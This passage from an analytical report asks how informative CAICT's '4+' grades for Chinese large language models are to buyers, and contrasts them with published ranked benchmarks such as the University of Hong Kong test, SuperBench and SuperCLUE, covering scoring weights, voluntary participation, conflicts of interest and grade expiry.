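Buyers' guides also cite the certificates. In August 2026, Haibi Research Institute (海比研究院) compared the models of four state-owned groups in *中国移动九天、中国电信星辰、中国联通元景、中国电科观澜*. It cites a CAICT Trusted AI certification for China Unicom's Yuanjing platform as a sign that safety has changed from a bonus into an entry requirement for suppliers. The guide does not name the test, its date or any grade, and the certificate is for the platform through which customers use models, not for a Yuanjing model. Haibi developed its scoring system with experts from several institutions it calls authoritative, including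 CAICT.

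## What the grade told a buyer

A buyer who reads "4+" as "a leading model" assumes that the grade separates better models from worse ones, that the models tested fairly represent the market, that the tester has no stake in the result, and that the result applies to the model now on sale. For CAICT's grades, the first assumption is the weakest, and the third is stronger than it first appears.

### Models with the same grade

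If several models share the top grade, a buyer can't use the grade to choose between them. The two known 4+ models took different tests, so their matching grades don't show that they performed equally well.

Ranked benchmarks from 2024 gave more detailed answers. The University of Hong Kong's test of January 2024 used more than 1,700 questions: over 1,300 with fixed answers, over 200 open-ended ones and over 200 safety prompts. At least three people scored each answer to the open-ended language questions from 1 to 7. Nine experts then divided 100 points between the three areas of the test, and their average gave the weights: 40.56% for language, 32.22% for subject knowledge and 27.22% for safety. These are some of the results that Jiang, Li and Miao published:

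| Rank of 14 | Model | Language | Subjects | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERNIE Bot 4.0 (Baidu) | 80.03 | 73.07 | 68.25 | 74.58 |
| 2 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 82.59 | 67.82 | 67.25 | 73.66 |
| 3 | Tongyi Qianwen 2 (Alibaba) | 75.22 | 77.19 | 64.64 | 72.97 |
| 4 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 80.60 | 65.79 | 59.00 | 69.95 |
| 6 | SenseNova (SenseTime) | 71.29 | 63.07 | 63.65 | 66.56 |
| 9 | 360GPT-S2-V9 (Qihoo 360) | 67.50 | 52.78 | 56.04 | 59.64 |

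A buyer who disagrees with the experts' weights can recalculate the total. Someone who mainly wants help with writing might give language 60% and the other two areas 20% each, which moves GPT-4 Turbo ahead of ERNIE, 76.6 to 76.3. A buyer who has only a single grade can't do this, because there are no scores to reweight.

The last row comes closest to a direct check on a CAICT result. Qihoo 360's V8 model was the first in China to pass CAICT's test of basic capabilities, in June 2023. Seven months later its successor, V9, came ninth, almost 15 points behind ERNIE Bot 4.0, which has no known CAICT grade. This is only one case, and it involves a pass and not a 4+, but it shows that the developer of the first model to pass can still be far from leading.

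The Hong Kong ranking is less precise than its decimals suggest. Jiang and colleagues warn that small gaps between scores may not be statistically significant, and sort the models into five tiers, with ERNIE, GPT-4 Turbo and Qianwen together at the top. The trouble with CAICT's scale is therefore the lack of published scores rather than the number of levels, since the Hong Kong team also used five but published the scores behind them.

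The ranking also depended on the language of the test. The later journal version, Li, Jiang and Liu (2025) in *AI Development and Innovation*, added an English test of 16 models, in which ERNIE came fifth, behind GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. A company choosing a model for customers abroad would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the Chinese table.

Tsinghua University's SuperBench, published in April 2024, also covered 14 models. Tsinghua's Basic Model Research Centre ran the test with the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory. Le reports in *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* that ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 were the best Chinese models, but that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-3 led in several areas, including coding and following human instructions. The researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese and top foreign models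 in writing code and operating in real-world environments.

Huanqiu covered the same test under a headline about ERNIE's impressive performance and picked out results in its favour. ERNIE had the highest safety score, 89.1, tied with Claude-3 for first place in mathematics, and led GLM-4 by 0.41 points in Chinese comprehension. These results are compatible with Le's account, because ERNIE was strong in some areas and behind in others. A buyer choosing a coding assistant needed to know which areas those were.

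The benchmarks differed on how ERNIE compared with GPT-4 Turbo. *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, in Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, reported that SuperCLUE put GPT-4 Turbo more than four points ahead in April 2024. ERNIE had been slightly ahead in Hong Kong's Chinese test. A buyer could at least see this disagreement and look for its cause in the questions or the scoring weights.

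In CAICT's defence, a conformity test is meant to show that a product meets requirements, whereas the top model in a ranking may still not be good enough to use. Qianwen 2 was the best of the 14 models at secondary-school mathematics in Chinese, with 60.8% of its answers correct. GPT-4 was the best at college level, with 46.5%. Neither model should be trusted to mark homework unsupervised, and a test with a fixed minimum score would make that clear.

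A grade that certifies a minimum standard is useful only if the buyer knows the minimum. CAICT's thresholds for 4+ are not publicly known, so a buyer can't tell whether a model with 60.8% in mathematics would have met them. And if the test was not meant to compare models, the grade doesn't support advertisers' claims that one of them leads.

### Who applies, and what gets published

Companies seem to volunteer for CAICT's assessments. CAICT invited providers of AI marketing and customer-service platforms to a first round of tests in 2026, and those interested had to register online by 30 June. Companies also register for its 2026 safety evaluations. CAICT runs those tests in June and July, then issues certificates and publicizes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies probably applied for the 4+ assessments too, though that is a different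 scheme and its rules may differ.

It is unclear whether applicants for a 4+ paid. The invitation to marketing platforms mentions no fee, but one could appear later in the contract for the test. A fee alone wouldn't discredit the grade, but it would matter more if a company could pay for a test, get a 3 and keep the result private. It is also unclear whether CAICT allowed that.

A buyer most needs to know what share of ordinary models get the top grade. Suppose that in a hypothetical market of ten models, three are leading models. All ten take the test, and all three leaders get a 4+.

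- If one of the other seven also gets a 4+, four models hold the grade, and the chance that any one of them is a leader is 3/4, or 75%.
- If five of the other seven get it, the chance is 3/8, or about 38%.
- If all ten get it, the chance is 30%, exactly what it was before the test.

The grade could be anything from strong evidence to no evidence, depending on how the other seven did. A count of models tested and grades awarded would alone let buyers judge how strong the evidence is.

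CAICT has published such a count elsewhere. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It classed one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of CAICT's reported safety results are anonymous, as ChinAI notes, so buyers learn that some models are dangerous but not which ones. The publicity for the 4+ ratings names the recipients but gives no totals.

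Buyers also couldn't use the known grades to compare Chinese models with foreign ones. Every known announcement concerns a Chinese model, and it is unclear whether CAICT graded any foreign ones. SenseTime said it was first "in China", a narrower claim than leading the field. The difference was large in early 2024, when ERNIE and GLM-4 trailed the leaders on SuperBench but would have led it without the foreign models.

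Voluntary application is a smaller problem for a buyer who only wants to know whether one product meets a list of requirements, because it doesn't matter to that buyer who else applied. Ranked benchmarks also leave models out. The Hong Kong team's Chinese test excluded Claude and Google's Bard because the team could reach them only through a web page, and it did not include Tencent's Hunyuan. SuperBench tested 14 models at a time when China alone had about 200. But the testers chose the models for these benchmarks, not the vendors, so Qihoo 360 could not withdraw from the Hong Kong table after coming ninth.

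### Drafters, testers and tested companies

SenseTime doesn't name the 60-odd organizations that wrote the standard behind its 4+, so it's unclear whether it was one of them. It does have a documented link to CAICT, since the two share the copyright of their December 2023 report on trustworthy large models. That report came out at least 16 months before SenseTime announced its grade.

Parts of the report read like a brochure. The first case study is of SenseTime's own SenseTrust, a set of tools for checking data and models and for detecting fakes. It is written in the company's voice ("we") and promises to detect new kinds of forgery more than 20% better than comparable products. The other three case studies feature Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu, which are all named as contributors to the report. In the main text, SenseTime and CAICT call for new standards and "authoritative" tools for testing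 large models. CAICT later supplied such tests, and SenseTime advertised its result in one of them.

A buyer can fairly conclude that CAICT and SenseTime had a working relationship, which SenseTime's announcement of the grade doesn't mention, but not that CAICT favoured SenseTime. CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute co-wrote the report, while its Institute of Artificial Intelligence led the multimodal assessment. The two institutes aren't independent of each other, since they belong to the same organization, but the grading may have involved nobody who worked on the report.

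It is also normal for industry to draft standards, since the companies that build a technology know which requirements make sense. The 22 drafters of the Internet Society of China's standard included model developers, chipmakers and likely customers, such as subsidiaries of oil and power companies. Customers have an interest in strict requirements, so a mixed group can partly offset the sellers' wishes.

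The more realistic worry is that the requirements were too easy, since a company is unlikely to vote for one that its own product fails. In the Internet Society's standard, the examples of acceptable technology include drafters' own products: Baidu's PaddlePaddle, Huawei's MindSpore and MTLink, which connects Moore Threads chips. This isn't improper, and rival products also qualify, but requirements written this way tend to describe what the drafters already have. If the same thing happened among the 60 organizations, many of them could pass the test comfortably, and too many models would get the same grade, which was the first problem.

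Academic benchmarks also have conflicts of interest. Tsinghua University's SuperBench ranked GLM-4 as one of the two best Chinese models, and ChinAI lists GLM-4 as the work of Tsinghua and Zhipu AI. The ranking was probably fair, since SuperCLUE also put GLM-4 in its first tier, but a reader who saw only the SuperBench table would have had to trust that it was.

They also have technical faults. Exam questions are easy to find online and can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this by using recent school entrance exams from 2023, mostly unpublished university exams, and mathematics problems whose numbers they had changed. They also tried an AI judge, a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, on four language tasks. It ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo second, ahead of GPT-4. The team suspected that the judge still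 favoured answers like its own and left its judgements out of the overall scores.

Readers know about that failure because the team published it. A buyer can use results from a tester with faults or connections, but needs enough detail to judge how much they matter. The Hong Kong test gave much more of that detail than the 4+ announcements did.

### How long a grade lasts

A grade applies to the version that was tested. The Hong Kong team listed exact versions, such as "gpt-4-0613" for GPT-4, so a buyer could check whether the model on sale was the one in the table. SenseTime's announcement names a member of a model family and its launch month, but gives no version number and no expiry date for the grade.

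The results most buyers care about, those for answering questions or solving problems, go out of date much faster than those for model development. A developer that could resume interrupted training in 2023 can almost certainly still do so, and Tencent's result for model development may still be valid even if the model it came from is no longer in use.

Rankings also go out of date, and the one Li and colleagues published in November 2025 was already outdated as a buying guide when it appeared. It included no model later than the first half of 2024, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek are missing. Li and colleagues kept the old selection so that all models faced the same questions and scoring rules.

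The usual remedy for an outdated grade is to repeat the test, as AIIA does with its FactTesting benchmark, also known as Fangsheng. This benchmark is more useful to a buyer than an old 4+ because it ranks models, and a newer version of a model can rank lower than its predecessor did. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that benchmark systems are continually upgraded as the technology changes. Another Chinese benchmark, Qiusuo, reached version 4.0 in October 2026.

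Standards now give such tests a firmer base. The national standard GB/T 45288.2-2025, from the Standardization Administration of China, spends about seven pages on metrics for comprehension and three on metrics for generation, then covers test methods and datasets. It does not rank models, but it helps buyers indirectly, because scores from two testers who follow it should at least mean the same thing.

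The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, also has two relevant recommendations, ITU-T F.748.44 and F.748.77. On 2 January, it posted a proposal from China Telecom, MIIT and others for a new standard on assessing multimodal models (ITU, 2025). CAICT launched its own domestic multimodal assessment the same month.

SuperCLUE's November 2026 ranking treats gaps of less than one point as ties. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into small differences, but a fixed cut-off can produce odd results. Applied to the 2024 Hong Kong scores, it would make ERNIE Bot 4.0 tie with GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo tie with Qianwen 2, even though ERNIE would still beat Qianwen by 1.61 points. Because the scores are available, a buyer can notice this and decide how much it matters.
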